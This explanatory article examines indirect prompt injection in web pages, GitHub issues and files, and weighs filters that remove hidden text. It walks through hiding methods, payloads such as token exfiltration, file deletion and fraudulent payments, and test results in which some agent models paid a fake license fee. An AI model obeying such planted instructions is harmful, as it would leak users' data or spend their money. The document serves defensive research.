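# Prompt injections in plain sight and the limits of filtering hidden text

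## What an agent reads, what a person sees, and what a visibility filter removes

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on AI systems that read outside material. The attacker writes instructions into a web page, an email or a file, and a language model later reads them while working for someone else. If the attack succeeds, the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of, or as well as, its user's. The attacker doesn't need access to the AI system, only to something it will read.

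The attack matters most for agents, which are language models that read outside material and can act through tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, count among web agents the programs that click through sites, the search features of chatbots, and tools that do one narrow job, such as collecting product data from shop listings. Anything an agent reads that comes from neither its user nor its operator is untrusted content. A model that can only write text might repeat a falsehood it found there, but one with access to a mailbox can do more harm. Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, describes a demonstration in which the security team at Brave, a browser company, attacked Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, using pages with instructions that a visitor could not see. When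 a user asked Comet only to summarize the page, it went on to take actions such as fetching one-time passwords from the user's email.

One defense against hidden injections is a visibility filter, which removes invisible text before the model reads the page. It does not remove an injection that a person could have read but did not notice.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Conventional software can keep commands apart from the data they work on. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data such as a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

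A language model's input has no such boundary between instructions and data. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the fetched page as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and it predicts the next token. David C gives the example of a recruiter's program that asks a model to score a CV. If a candidate writes an instruction to approve them into the CV, the model receives it in the same sequence as the recruiter's own instruction. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as programmers prevented SQL injection.

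Developers label the parts of the stream with special markers that show which text came from the user and which from a tool such as a web browser, and they train the model to rank the user above the tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much these labels affect the model's internal activations. They put the same web text under each label and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from those activations. Because the wording never changed, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied the probe to text written the way a user writes but labeled as tool output. In three of the models, it still gave the user role a probability of 79% or more, so the style of the text outweighed its label.

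The measure also predicted behavior. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the agent follows the injection) rose from 2% where the probe found the least confusion to 70% where it found the most. Models do often ignore injected commands, and in another experiment a plain injected request to leak a file worked at most 2% of the time on every model but one. The separation is therefore a tendency learned in training, and wording can defeat it.

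This mechanism does not depend on whether a person could see the injected text. Any sign of whether it was visible to a person has to come from the form in which the model receives the page.

### The form in which a page reaches the model

A web server sends a browser HTML, a text file that mixes the words of the page with markup, and HTTP headers, short lines of technical information that the browser does not display. The browser applies style rules and draws the result. An agent's developer can capture the page at any of these stages, and that choice, called the page representation, determines which words the model gets.

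Extracted plain text is the simplest form in which an agent reads a page. A program deletes the markup and passes on the words. Color, size and position are lost, so white text on a white background looks like any other text. Extractors differ in which words they keep. MDN's *Node*, a reference page for web developers, contrasts the browser's textContent, which returns text whatever its styling, with innerText, which follows the style rules and leaves out hidden elements.

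HTML contains the whole file, including comments that browsers don't display and the style rules that show when a passage is invisible. It is also long. In an example from Vardanyan, a single form field for a weight in kilograms takes more than 100 lines. The raw response is even longer because it adds the headers.

A rendered snapshot is taken after the browser has built the page. It is usually a text outline drawn from the accessibility tree, the structure that browsers maintain for screen readers, and it lists headings, links, buttons and fields with their labels. Vardanyan's weight field shrinks to two entries in this outline. The outline omits comments and decorative markup. It also omits a button's purpose if the developer never labeled the button, and it may not show which of two overlapping elements is on top.

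A screenshot comes closest to what a person sees. It leaves out everything the browser does not draw, and it includes text that pages such as Google Sheets paint directly as graphics, which the HTML and the accessibility tree do not expose. But it covers only the part of the page inside the window. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of how to recognize different agents, gives the example of a button below the window's edge. An agent working from screenshots may have to scroll to find the button, while an agent reading page code may already have it.

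Khodayari and colleagues tested how a page's format affects how often models follow injections in it. They took 100 distinct injections from real web pages and asked 13 models to summarize each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. Models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on HTML, 1.1% on snapshots and 0.2% on raw responses. The researchers' explanation is that markup shows when an instruction sits in a comment or an invisible block, while in plain text it looks like any other sentence. Errors account for part of the difference, because the input was too long for some models in about a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the raw-response runs. The snapshot result is better evidence that format matters, since few of those runs ended in errors and the rate was still less than a third of the plain-text rate. The test used only summaries, so the figures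 do not measure how often an agent with tools would act on an injection. Most of the injections were also hidden, and the markup around a visible injection gives models no similar clue.

Developers also have a reason to give agents more of the page. *Read More, Think More* (2026) found that stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1, did better on web tasks with HTML than with the accessibility tree, while weaker open models often did worse. A team that uses HTML for this reason also gives its agent every hidden passage in the file.

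The gap between display and extraction also exists in PDFs. Murray (2025) found in *PhantomLint* that a human reader cannot see text in a switched-off layer or beyond the outer boundary of the page, and a common extraction tool misses it, but it still reached ChatGPT when he uploaded the file.

### How a visibility filter works

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections they had found into hidden and visible, and their procedure includes the steps a filter would take. They counted injections in headers, comments and metadata as hidden without testing them, because that text never appears on the page. For the rest, they loaded each page in Chrome, waited 30 seconds for scripts to add content, then found the injected text and inspected the element that held it.

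This inspection counted text as hidden if its element failed any one of several checks. Style rules might switch the element off, shrink its box to almost nothing, or clip it away. The text might be too small to read or too close in color to its background. Designers express this closeness as a contrast ratio, from 1 for identical colors to 21 for black on white. The element might also sit outside the visible area of the page or be covered by another element. A program can test for covering by querying the browser for the top element at a given point on the screen. If that is not the element with the text, another one is covering it.

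A filter applies the same checks to all the text on a page, drops whatever fails and passes the rest to the model. Every check needs a cut-off, which determines how much small or pale text gets through.

Murray's tool instead compares the text in the file with the text visible on the page. It flags passages worded like instructions to a language model, makes an image of the smallest region that holds each passage, and runs text recognition on the image. Words that are in the file but not in the recognized text must be hidden, whatever method was used to hide them. This comparison also needs a cut-off for contrast, because the recognition software could read nearly white letters on a white page that no person would notice. Murray therefore blurs low-contrast regions first, to limit the software to what a person could see.

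Some agents already use a partial filter. The text-based test software in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) trims the accessibility tree to visible, clickable elements before passing it to the model.

All of this rests on two assumptions, the first being that attackers hide their text from people. Murray includes that aim in his description of the problem, and The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* (2026) likewise describes Google DeepMind's "content injection traps" as instructions placed in comments, style rules and image data where humans never notice them.

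The other assumption is that people could check whatever remains. Murray's own paper prints many injected instructions as examples, so a detector that looks only at wording would flag it. Murray counts such a flag as a false alarm, so his tool ignores any instruction that a reader can see. That is the right result for a paper about prompt injection, but the wrong one for an email whose legible third paragraph tells an agent to forward the user's messages.

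### Hidden text and unnoticed text

Hidden text is present in a page or file but does not appear to a person who views it normally. A visible injection is one that such a person could read, whether or not they do. People miss visible text in several ways.

A visible injection can still go unnoticed. It may be in pale gray text on white, which a person would find only by looking for it, or deep in something long, such as a list with dozens of entries. It may also read as ordinary prose. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible requests. A person could read every word of such a message and see routine office business. Or the user may never look at the page, having sent the agent to avoid reading it.

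A visibility filter can catch faint text if its designer sets the contrast cut-off high enough. Text that is buried, plausible or unread has normal size, color and position, so it passes the filter at any sensible setting.

### A test page about bin collections

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small experiment with both hidden and visible injections. Saxton published a fake British local council page about rubbish collection, with six planted instructions for any AI assistant that read it. He tested it on 15 September 2026 against the system of agents he keeps at home, then took the page down. He describes all six instructions as hidden, though one was a note in plain view. An ideal visibility filter, one that removes exactly what a person viewing the page would not see, would have treated the instructions quite differently than his text extractors did.

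| Where the instruction sat | Saxton's text extractors | An ideal visibility filter |
|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | dropped it | drops it: browsers do not display comments |
| Block that the style rules switch off | passed it on | drops it: the browser does not draw it |
| White text on a white background | passed it on | drops it: no contrast |
| Alternative text of an image | dropped it | drops it: a viewer sees the image instead |
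| One-pixel element marked as hidden from screen readers | passed it on | drops it: too small to see |
| Visible note addressed to AI assistants | passed it on | keeps it |

The extractors collect only text nodes, which hold a page's running words, so they missed the comment and the alternative text regardless of visibility. The other four instructions reached the models as ordinary page text, alongside the collection days. An agent that read the accessibility tree would have received the alternative text, as the image's label, but not the switched-off block or the one-pixel element. The ideal filter removes every instruction except the note.

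Together, the six instructions directed the reader to write a file, run a command, create a task, email configuration files to an outside address, start another agent, and tell Saxton that a £52 subscription was free. He does not say where each request appeared, so any of them could have been in the note.

Saxton asked his question about the bins from his phone, through a run configured like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that had a command line and could write files, create tasks and send email. All three gave the correct prices and days, listed the four instructions that had reached them as untrusted text, and acted on none of them. He then checked his system and found no new files, tasks or agents, and no sent mail.

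This is one person's test, with one page and three questions, and the same person wrote the attack and built the system under attack, so it cannot establish an attack success rate. Saxton relies on limits enforced by software outside the model, not on this result. He expects the next page to have different wording, and he calls a refusal that the model chooses "a behaviour, not a control".

The filter would have cut the number of instructions reaching his assistants from four to one, but the outcome would have been the same. The remaining instruction might have worked against a model that follows instructions more readily. Someone who asks an assistant about bin day from a phone gets an answer without opening the page, so only the assistant reads a note there, even one in plain view.

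## Two counts of injected text on the web and how much of it is visible

Saxton chose to use one visible instruction and five hidden ones. On real websites, the share of injections that are visible limits how much a filter for hidden text can do, and two teams published very different figures for that share in 2026. Khodayari and colleagues classed only 1.5% of the injections they found as visible. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) that visible plain text was the most common delivery method, at 37.8%. Much of the gap comes from where each team looked and what it called visible.

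### A search for stock phrases

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website) for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. The pages came mainly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with others from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet. They accepted matches in HTTP headers without review and checked the others. This left 15,387 confirmed injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts, or about one page in every 100,000.

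Visitors never see most of this text on screen. More than half of the injections, 7,887, were in HTTP headers, usually in invented fields with names like X-AI and X-LLM. Another 1,996 were in structured data, the machine-readable blocks that sites supply to search engines, while 675 were in comments and 221 in page metadata. Together these total 10,779, or 70% of all injections.

The remaining 4,608 were in HTML elements, the part of a page that a browser can draw. The researchers loaded these pages in January 2026, about three months after the October 2025 snapshot in which they had found most of the injections. By then 1,583 of the 4,608 injections had disappeared, and another 86 were on pages that would not load. Of the other 2,939, 2,703 were hidden and 236 were visible. The visible injections were therefore about 8% of those the researchers could still judge, but about 5% of all 4,608.

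| Denominator | Injections | Visible share (236 injections) |
|---|---|---|
| All confirmed injections | 15,387 | 1.5% |
| Injections in HTML elements | 4,608 | 5.1% |
| Injections in HTML elements that the researchers could still judge | 2,939 | 8.0% |

The 1.5% figure suits an agent that reads the raw response, including headers. For an agent that reads extracted text, 8.0% is the better starting point because it covers only text that a browser could have drawn and that was still available to inspect.

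The visible share of the HTML cases is uncertain because 1,669 injections had disappeared or sat on unreachable pages. If all of them had been visible, the share would be 41% instead of 5.1%. That is an extreme assumption, but the missing texts may well differ from the surviving ones. The researchers say injections disappeared for reasons such as deactivated listings, changed forms and removed content, and people normally read listings and forms. Some injections may still have been on their pages, because a site can send a different page to an automated browser. The researchers therefore reloaded pages in an ordinary browser window and checked them by hand, but they still describe this group as ambiguous.

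All 236 visible injections were on 34 hosts. The researchers grouped all the injections in the collection, visible or not, into 363 templates by wording, and 54 of these account for 95% of cases. A single site that adds or drops a template can therefore noticeably change the visible share.

### What the tests count as hidden

The contrast test caught 2,397 of the 2,703 injections, more than any other test. Khodayari and colleagues describe the technique as matching the text color to the background, but their program flagged any text with a contrast ratio below 4.5. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines set that minimum for normal-size text so that people with weak eyesight can read it. Pure red letters on a white page have a ratio of 4.0, and the pale gray that many sites use for captions is closer to 3. Most people read both without trouble, but the test would flag both as hidden. The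 researchers did not separately count text that nearly matches its background, so their figures don't show how many of the 2,397 were white on white and how many were merely pale.

The researchers' viewport test raises a similar problem. It only compares an element's position with the viewport, the part of a page that fits in the browser window. The test flagged 1,802 injections, spread over 131 of the 139 hosts that had hidden injections in HTML elements. The researchers separately counted text pushed far off the page with large negative offsets, and found only 20 cases. Their description of the procedure does not mention scrolling. If the program did not scroll, it would have classed everything below the first screen as hidden, including the last paragraph of a long article.

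Of the 236 visible injections, 69% were at the top left of the page, and sidebars and footers held 1.3% or less. The researchers think the people who planted them wanted models to read the text early. But a test that looks only at the first screen would produce the same pattern wherever people had put their text.

Despite these problems, the finding that most injections in HTML elements are hidden still holds. The 2,703 hidden injections failed the tests 8,726 times in total, more than three times each on average, and the most common combination was tiny type, low contrast and another element on top. In 1,358 cases the letters were one pixel high or less. Another element covered 1,860 of the injections. If those 1,860 were truly out of sight, no more than 843 can have been labelled hidden for contrast or position alone. If visitors could read all 843, the visible share of the cases that the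 researchers could judge would rise from 8.0% to 37%. The real figure is probably well below 37%, because many of the 843 must have failed other tests. One weakness in this estimate is that a cookie notice also covers text until the visitor closes it, and the researchers do not say how they handled such notices.

### Visible text in page footers

Unit 42 drew its figures from its own telemetry, the data its systems collect as they scan pages. Visible plain text is the largest category at 37.8%, followed by prompts stored in the attributes of HTML tags (19.8%) and prompts that style rules keep the browser from displaying (16.9%). Text shrunk to zero size accounts for 6.5%, text in the color of its background for 4.9% and text placed off the screen for 3.5%. The remaining 10.6% is listed as "others".

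Two of the twelve cases the team describes in detail are visible plain text in footers. One is on a site that impersonates the betting platform 1win. Its footer presents the site as the platform's official one for India and recommends it as the only trusted source. Unit 42 treats this as an attempt to make AI systems recommend a phishing site, rates it high severity, and notes that viewers typically overlook footers.

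The other case is at the end of a page on a personal website, in what looks like a copyright notice. After the usual limits on copying, the notice addresses readers who work at a company. Unit 42 classes it as an attempt to make a model reveal sensitive information, such as a company's contact data, and rates it critical, its highest severity level.

Both texts are visible to anyone who scrolls to the bottom of the page, so a visibility filter should not remove them. But if the page is longer than the window, the viewport test that Khodayari and colleagues used would class them as hidden. A filter built on that test would remove them, along with the rest of the footer and, on a long page, most of the article.

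Visible injections also turn up outside footers. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live cases that the security company Forcepoint found in April 2026 by searching for four trigger phrases. Four were in comments, four were hidden by style rules or classes, and one was in metadata. The tenth was visible in a content card, one of the boxes that make up many modern pages. It asks for a command that would delete a directory, apparently one with backups. Sewani suggests that whoever planted it either did not care whether people saw it or expected nobody to read that part of the page. He picked the ten as examples, so they can't be used to estimate how often injections are visible.

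### Why the two shares differ

HTTP headers explain little of the gap, although they are the most obvious difference between the two counts. They make up half of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues counted, and Unit 42 has no named category for them. Excluding headers leaves 7,500 injections in the larger study, of which 236 (3.1%) are visible.

The two counts are more comparable when limited to text that could have been displayed. Without the prompts in tag attributes and the unexplained "others", visible plain text makes up 54% of Unit 42's count. The matching figure for the web-wide count is 8.0%, so the gap is still nearly sevenfold.

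Different definitions explain some of the remaining difference. Unit 42 defines visible plaintext as a prompt placed as plain text within web content and describes no cut-off for size, color or position. A gray line at the bottom of a long page could count as visible under that definition, while Khodayari and colleagues would have called it hidden because of both its color and its position. The categories also differ. Both security companies found a site with a prompt that tells an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, but Sewani describes it as an HTML comment and Unit 42 classifies it as text hidden by style rules.

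The two samples also differ in the kinds of injection they contain. Requests to destroy data make up 14.2% of the intents in Unit 42's telemetry. The nearest category in the web-wide count is injected commands, such as an order to delete a database or wipe a disk, which make up 157 of 15,387 injections, about 1%. Unit 42's company sells protection against malicious pages, so its telemetry probably includes a higher proportion of them than an archive of the general web does. Unit 42's detector may also be better or worse at finding visible text than text assembled by a script, but the team has published nothing that would show which.

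Unit 42 also does not say how many detections its percentages are based on, so 37.8% could describe dozens of texts or thousands. It is also unclear whether the percentages count pages or individual prompts. One scam page in its collection contained 24 separate injection attempts, many of them hidden, and about a quarter of the pages had more than one. Counting by prompt would give the scam page much more weight than counting by page.

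The 1.5% figure underestimates how much injected page text a person could read, because it includes headers and leaves out text that is only pale or further down the page. The 37.8% figure covers one company's detections. Visible injections are a minority in both studies, but not rare enough in either for a developer to ignore.

### Injections without a stock phrase

A search for stock phrases finds only injections that contain one. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of their injections tell the model to drop its current task for another, and they conclude that people who plant such text replace instructions directly and seldom use subtle persuasion. They limit this conclusion to the texts they observed. This limit is important because most of those texts were collected for containing phrases about ignoring instructions.

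One of their examples is an editor's note in the middle of an article that asks AI aggregators to put a particular source in all relevant feeds and tells them to ignore earlier instructions. Without the words about earlier instructions, a model might still act on the request, but a search for override phrases would not find it. The betting site's footer raises the same difficulty. A phrase search could not distinguish a footer that called itself the only trusted source, and addressed no machine, from ordinary advertising.

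Injections written as visible, ordinary prose are also the most likely to be discarded in the later stages of a search. Sewani points out that the phrases his team searched for also appear in blog posts, product documentation and threat reports by people trying to stop these attacks. To tell a real injection from a quoted one, he asks whether the text commands an AI or serves as an example, and whether someone has hidden it. The second test is sensible when a search returns too many matches, but it makes visible injections less likely to be recognized as real.

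Google also got many false matches when it scanned Common Crawl for injections in 2026. It searched for patterns, then had its Gemini model classify each match, partly by whether the suspicious text fit the document's narrative or looked out of place, and people reviewed the results. An injection that blended into the surrounding text would probably not match a pattern, and if it did, it would look as if it belonged. Google acknowledges that its method might miss uncommon wording.

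Searching by meaning instead of by phrase is hard at this scale because injections are so rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged only one harmless page in a thousand would flag 1.2 million of the 1.2 billion URLs, about a hundred for every page with a confirmed injection, and people would have to sort through them. Khodayari and colleagues add that a language model used as the detector may obey the text it is checking. They call their count a lower bound because it may miss implicit, obfuscated and non-English injections, and they did not search images.

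Common Crawl leaves out much of what agents read. It contains few pages behind a login, and Google notes that the archive skips most social media. Private email is not on the public web. A site can also show its injection only to AI agents and send the archive's crawler a clean page. The counts therefore don't measure how much injected text, hidden or visible, is in those places.

### Who plants the text, and why

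Site owners plant most of the injected text on their own pages. Khodayari and colleagues found 78.4% of injections in content that the site itself publishes, 20.1% in content on platforms that host other people's pages, and 1.4% in content from user interactions. Among the pages that had an injection in October 2025 and an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 65% already had an injection in the earlier copy. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains than on obscure ones, although job listings, web hosting and shopping sites had high rates even among fairly popular domains.

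Many of the site owners are trying to keep machines away. Khodayari and colleagues read the injections and labeled them by purpose. The categories overlap because an injection can have more than one purpose.

| What the text asks for | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Useless output, such as random strings or endless repetition | 8,469 | 1,840 |
| Do not collect or reuse personal information, copyrighted work or posts | 4,093 | 1,795 |
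| Reveal that the reader is an AI, for example by including a set phrase | 3,096 | 245 |
| An override with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Favorable treatment, such as promotion, citations or good reviews | 1,521 | 139 |
| Commands, such as deleting a database | 157 | 24 |
| Secrets, such as the system prompt or access keys | 13 | 10 |

The researchers classify requests for useless output as offensive, though they also say that the main targets are crawlers and scrapers and that the central conflict is between content owners and automated data collection. A writer who hopes a scraper will collect nonsense instead of an essay is defending the essay. Unit 42 found one such request, for the word "cabbage" five million times, in hidden text on a web developer's site and rated it low severity.

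Site owners use the requests to reveal an AI reader to screen out automated entries. They add text to a job advertisement or sign-up form telling any AI that responds to use a certain phrase, then discard the entries that contain it. In 598 cases the text is instead a honeypot, which directs the agent to do something revealing, such as contact an address where the owner can record the visit. These texts are still injections and can do some harm. A user who wants a summary may get random words, even if the site owner only meant to stop a scraper.

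Unit 42 opens the article on its findings with a visible note advising people not to feed the page to an AI agent, and a visible directive telling agents to treat the examples as educational and not follow them. A count based only on whether a page gives commands to an AI would include this article.

So not every injection counted is an attack. The whole collection contains 13 requests for secrets and 157 commands, and some of those are plainly jokes or threats aimed at scrapers. The 1,521 requests for favorable treatment are a more common and more ordinary kind of manipulation, and include 502 demands for positive reviews and 48 attempts to make a hiring system prefer a job candidate. Most of these authors want something specific from a machine, and many have no reason to let people see the request.

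Google published a scan with similar results in the same week of April 2026 as Forcepoint's ten cases, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance on how an AI should summarize the page, or attempts to gain an advantage in search results or keep agents away. One site sent AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A small number were instructions to hand over data or delete a user's files, but Google thought that most came from individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks. It saw little sign that attackers were using the more advanced methods researchers had already published.

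Google repeated the scan on several versions of the Common Crawl archive and found that the number of injections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It does not give the counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Common Crawl's monthly snapshots also vary between 2 and 3 billion pages, and Google does not say whether it adjusted for their size. Khodayari and colleagues note that neither this scan nor Unit 42's article estimates how common injections are on the web as a whole.

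Google did not sort its findings by visibility. It described one prank, an instruction to change the assistant's tone, as invisible on the page. It also reported that a long search-ranking prompt, apparently generated by an automated marketing tool, was inserted into a website's text, but did not say whether visitors could read it.

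## What removing hidden text achieves in tests

In both web counts, most injected text was hidden, so a filter that removes hidden text should stop many attacks. The clearest evidence for this comes from GitHub, where programmers store code and discuss changes to it.

### Stripping comments on GitHub

Many GitHub projects now have agents that label new issues (bug reports and requests) or review pull requests (proposed code changes), and anyone with an account can file an issue. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub does not display. Almost all the hidden text was in HTML comments. GitHub leaves these out of the displayed page, but most agents receive them because they read the raw text.

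The researchers confirmed 43 attacks on other people's agents. In one, from July 2026, a bug report about Google's Gemini command-line tool contained a comment with instructions for the project's agent that spots duplicate reports. The instructions were to copy an access token, in encoded form, to a place where a later step in the automated process might publish it. A maintainer who opened the report saw only a complaint about special characters in a key.

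Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attacks offline, with five models in the role of the targeted agents. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them. After the researchers stripped the HTML comments, no model carried out any of the attacks.

Stripping comments takes little effort, requires no cut-off for text size or color, and works however the attack is worded. Identifying attacks by their wording proved much harder. In the second round of checks, a language model labeled 1,019 items as attacks, and the researchers confirmed only 32.

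But the fall to zero follows from how they built the collection. They gathered only hidden injections, and all 43 were in comments, so stripping comments was bound to remove them. They did not count injections in an issue's visible title, even if the issue also contained hidden text. So the replay can't show how well a filter would work against all the injections people plant on GitHub.

### The Hidden-in-Plain-Text benchmark

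Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, tested filtering on a wider mix of injections. Their benchmark covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and passes them to a language model to write the answer.

The collection has 6,200 pages in the style of social media posts, with instructions planted through five carriers. The first two are hidden spans, which are pieces of text that the page's code conceals, and off-screen text, which sits outside the area the browser shows. The next two are alternative text, which describes an image, and ARIA attributes, which are labels that browsers pass to screen readers. The fifth is zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen and can disguise the words around them. Each page with an injection has a harmless counterpart.

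Guo and Wei compared three defenses. The first, sanitizing, is the closest to a visibility filter. A standard cleaning library deletes hidden and off-screen elements and risky attributes, and keeps the visible text. The second, normalizing, deletes zero-width characters and replaces lookalike characters with ordinary ones. The third requires the model to cite a retrieved passage for every sentence, and the system regenerates any sentence without a citation. Guo and Wei also prompted the model not to follow instructions in the retrieved text.

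The table gives the attack success rate for each carrier, in percent.

| Carrier | No defense | Sanitizing | Normalizing | All three defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden spans | 34.0 | 12.3 | 33.1 | 5.0 |
| Off-screen text | 30.1 | 9.8 | 29.3 | 4.6 |
| Alternative text | 27.8 | 11.1 | 27.0 | 4.8 |
| ARIA attributes | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 5.1 |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2 | 23.0 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
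| Average | 24.9 | 13.1 | 21.3 | 4.7 |

Sanitizing alone cut the average by nearly half. It prevented 60% to 67% of successful attacks through hidden spans, off-screen text and alternative text, and almost none through the other two carriers. Normalizing cut zero-width attacks by two-thirds and barely affected the rest. A filter made of specific checks misses any hiding method its designer left out. Murray makes the same point about documents, where an attacker can cover text with an image or clip it to an area of zero size, and he concludes that a detector should not depend on the hiding method.

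The table has no column for attribution alone, but the ARIA row gives a rough idea of its effect. Sanitizing and normalizing did little there, but all three defenses together cut the rate from 9.6% to 5.1%, so most of the drop probably came from attribution.

Guo and Wei also sorted the attacks that still succeeded with defenses on. Of these, 49% were instructions in visible body text, 31% used zero-width or lookalike characters inside code, and in the remaining 20% the user's own question resembled the injected task. Attribution, which does not depend on whether text is hidden, was the most effective defense against the visible instructions and cut their success by 78%.

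Sanitizing may work better on hidden text than the table suggests. About half of the benchmark's pages (3,090) are variants with visible text, and Guo and Wei do not report separate success rates for visible and hidden text. Some of the attacks that survived sanitizing may have been in visible text that the sanitizer correctly kept.

Sanitizing and normalizing made the system slightly worse and slower. The search's mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the first result is always relevant and falls as the first relevant result moves down the list, dropped from 0.462 to 0.450. The share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points. Sanitizing added 31 milliseconds to a typical response time of one second. Guo and Wei warn that sanitizing may also lower recall, the share of relevant passages that the search finds, but they did not measure recall. These figures come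 from one collection of social-style pages, and a site that keeps more of its content in collapsed or hidden elements would lose more.

Guo and Wei repeated the test on 2,350 real blog, documentation and forum pages, first with the original injections and then with adaptive ones written to get past defenses. The adaptive injections raised the success rate from 22.7% to 28.9% without a defense and from 12.0% to 15.8% with sanitizing. Sanitizing therefore prevented 45% of successes with the adaptive injections, compared with 47% with the originals. This supports filtering, since a deleted instruction fails however well it is worded. But they describe no attackers who responded to the filter by making their text visible.

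The four models tested are open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. They are much weaker than the models in current commercial agents, so the differences between defenses are more informative than the absolute rates.

### Why flattening a page helps the attacker

Sanitizing deletes hidden text, but a developer can also keep the text and let the model see that it is hidden. The best evidence on this option is the summarizing test by Khodayari and colleagues, in which models followed injections in 3.9% of runs on plain text and 1.1% of runs on HTML.

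Flattening a page removes the tags and style rules that mark an instruction as hidden. In the text the model receives, the instruction looks like another paragraph of the article, and nothing shows that visitors can't see it.

Text extraction loses the same information in Office files. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) examines ten widely used programs that extract text from Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. It identifies 19 places in these formats where at least one program passed on content that a person would not see. In one test file, Word would hide a false claim of a security certification, but two common extractors output it as an ordinary sentence of the report. The claim contained no instruction for a prompt injection detector to find, but a visibility filter would have removed it.

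Flattening also makes harmless work a little harder. *MemoPhishAgent* (2026) compared formats for an agent that detects phishing pages. The agent did about equally well on HTML and on Markdown, a light format that keeps headings and links, but on plain text its recall (the share of phishing pages it caught) fell by a few points.

Long inputs complicate the comparison between HTML and plain text, since about a fifth of the HTML runs ended in errors. Leaving out the failed runs raises the rate at which models followed the injection in HTML only from 1.1% to about 1.4%. But small models failed most often, in 16.2% of their runs across all formats, and they also followed the injection most often, in 8.0% of plain-text runs, against 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The HTML rate might therefore have been higher if small models could have processed the whole page.

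### Deleting hidden text or marking it

No test here compares deleting hidden text with marking it as hidden. HTML comes close to marking, since the hidden text stays in the input along with the code that hides it. If that code explains the difference between the HTML and plain-text rates, it prevented about 70% of the successes seen on plain text. The experiment also tested rendered snapshots, which mix the two approaches because they omit some hidden elements and keep others, such as text in the color of its background.

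Deleting hidden text protects better than marking it when the filter is right, because a model can't obey text it never receives. A model that receives marked text still has to decide correctly whether to follow it. In six runs, models pointed out the injection and then followed it anyway, for example by switching to German as instructed on the page. Ye and colleagues found that the style of a text can outweigh its role label, which is another reason to doubt that models would always heed a label saying "hidden".

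Marking hidden text does less damage than deleting it when the filter is wrong. If a filter mistakes a pale but legible footnote for hidden text, the model can still read the footnote if it was marked, but never learns it existed if it was deleted. Marking also lets a model warn its user. The closed-source models in the experiment identified the injection in 25.1% of runs, though the small models did so in only 4.8%. A developer who deletes hidden text can preserve some of this benefit by having the filter show the removed text to the user but not to the model.

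Deleting hidden text and keeping such a record looks like the better default for an agent that can send money or run commands. Marking the text is more attractive for an agent that only summarizes documents, because a missing passage may do more harm than an injected sentence.

### A library that charged people and agents

Filtering is less effective when the visible page contains the same request as the hidden text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a report by the research team at the security company Zscaler, describes one such site, which posed as the documentation for a Python library (a package of ready-made code) called requests-secure-v2. The site's operators filled its code with search terms so that it would rank highly when a developer, or an agent working for one, searched for the library or for help with an error.

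The site had two sets of hidden instructions. One was in JSON-LD, a format for structured data, and described a $3 developer license as the fix for an error about a missing license key, with a link for paying by card. The other, in a block of text placed far outside the left edge of the page, presented the purchase as a routine step in fixing the error. The site also contained a script that would send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a fixed address and then display a fake key.

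Anyone who opened the site in a desktop browser saw what looked like ordinary documentation, with a request to buy the same key by card or cryptocurrency. The operators were trying to cheat human developers as well.

Zscaler built an agent with tools for browsing and paying, gave it no spending limit, and ran it in a closed environment where no real money could move. Of the 26 models it tested in the agent, four paid: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.2 90B Vision, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. A spending limit might not have stopped them. Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, suspects that the operators kept the price low to stay within typical agents' limits and avoid fraud alerts, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*.

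A visibility filter would have removed the off-screen block, and also the JSON-LD if it covered structured data. This would have taken away the step-by-step directions and the claim that a payment fixes the error, but left the fake documentation, the visible price and the payment options. The filter would not have disabled the script either, because the browser runs a page's scripts regardless of what text the filter passes to the model. An agent that chose to pay would still have triggered the script.

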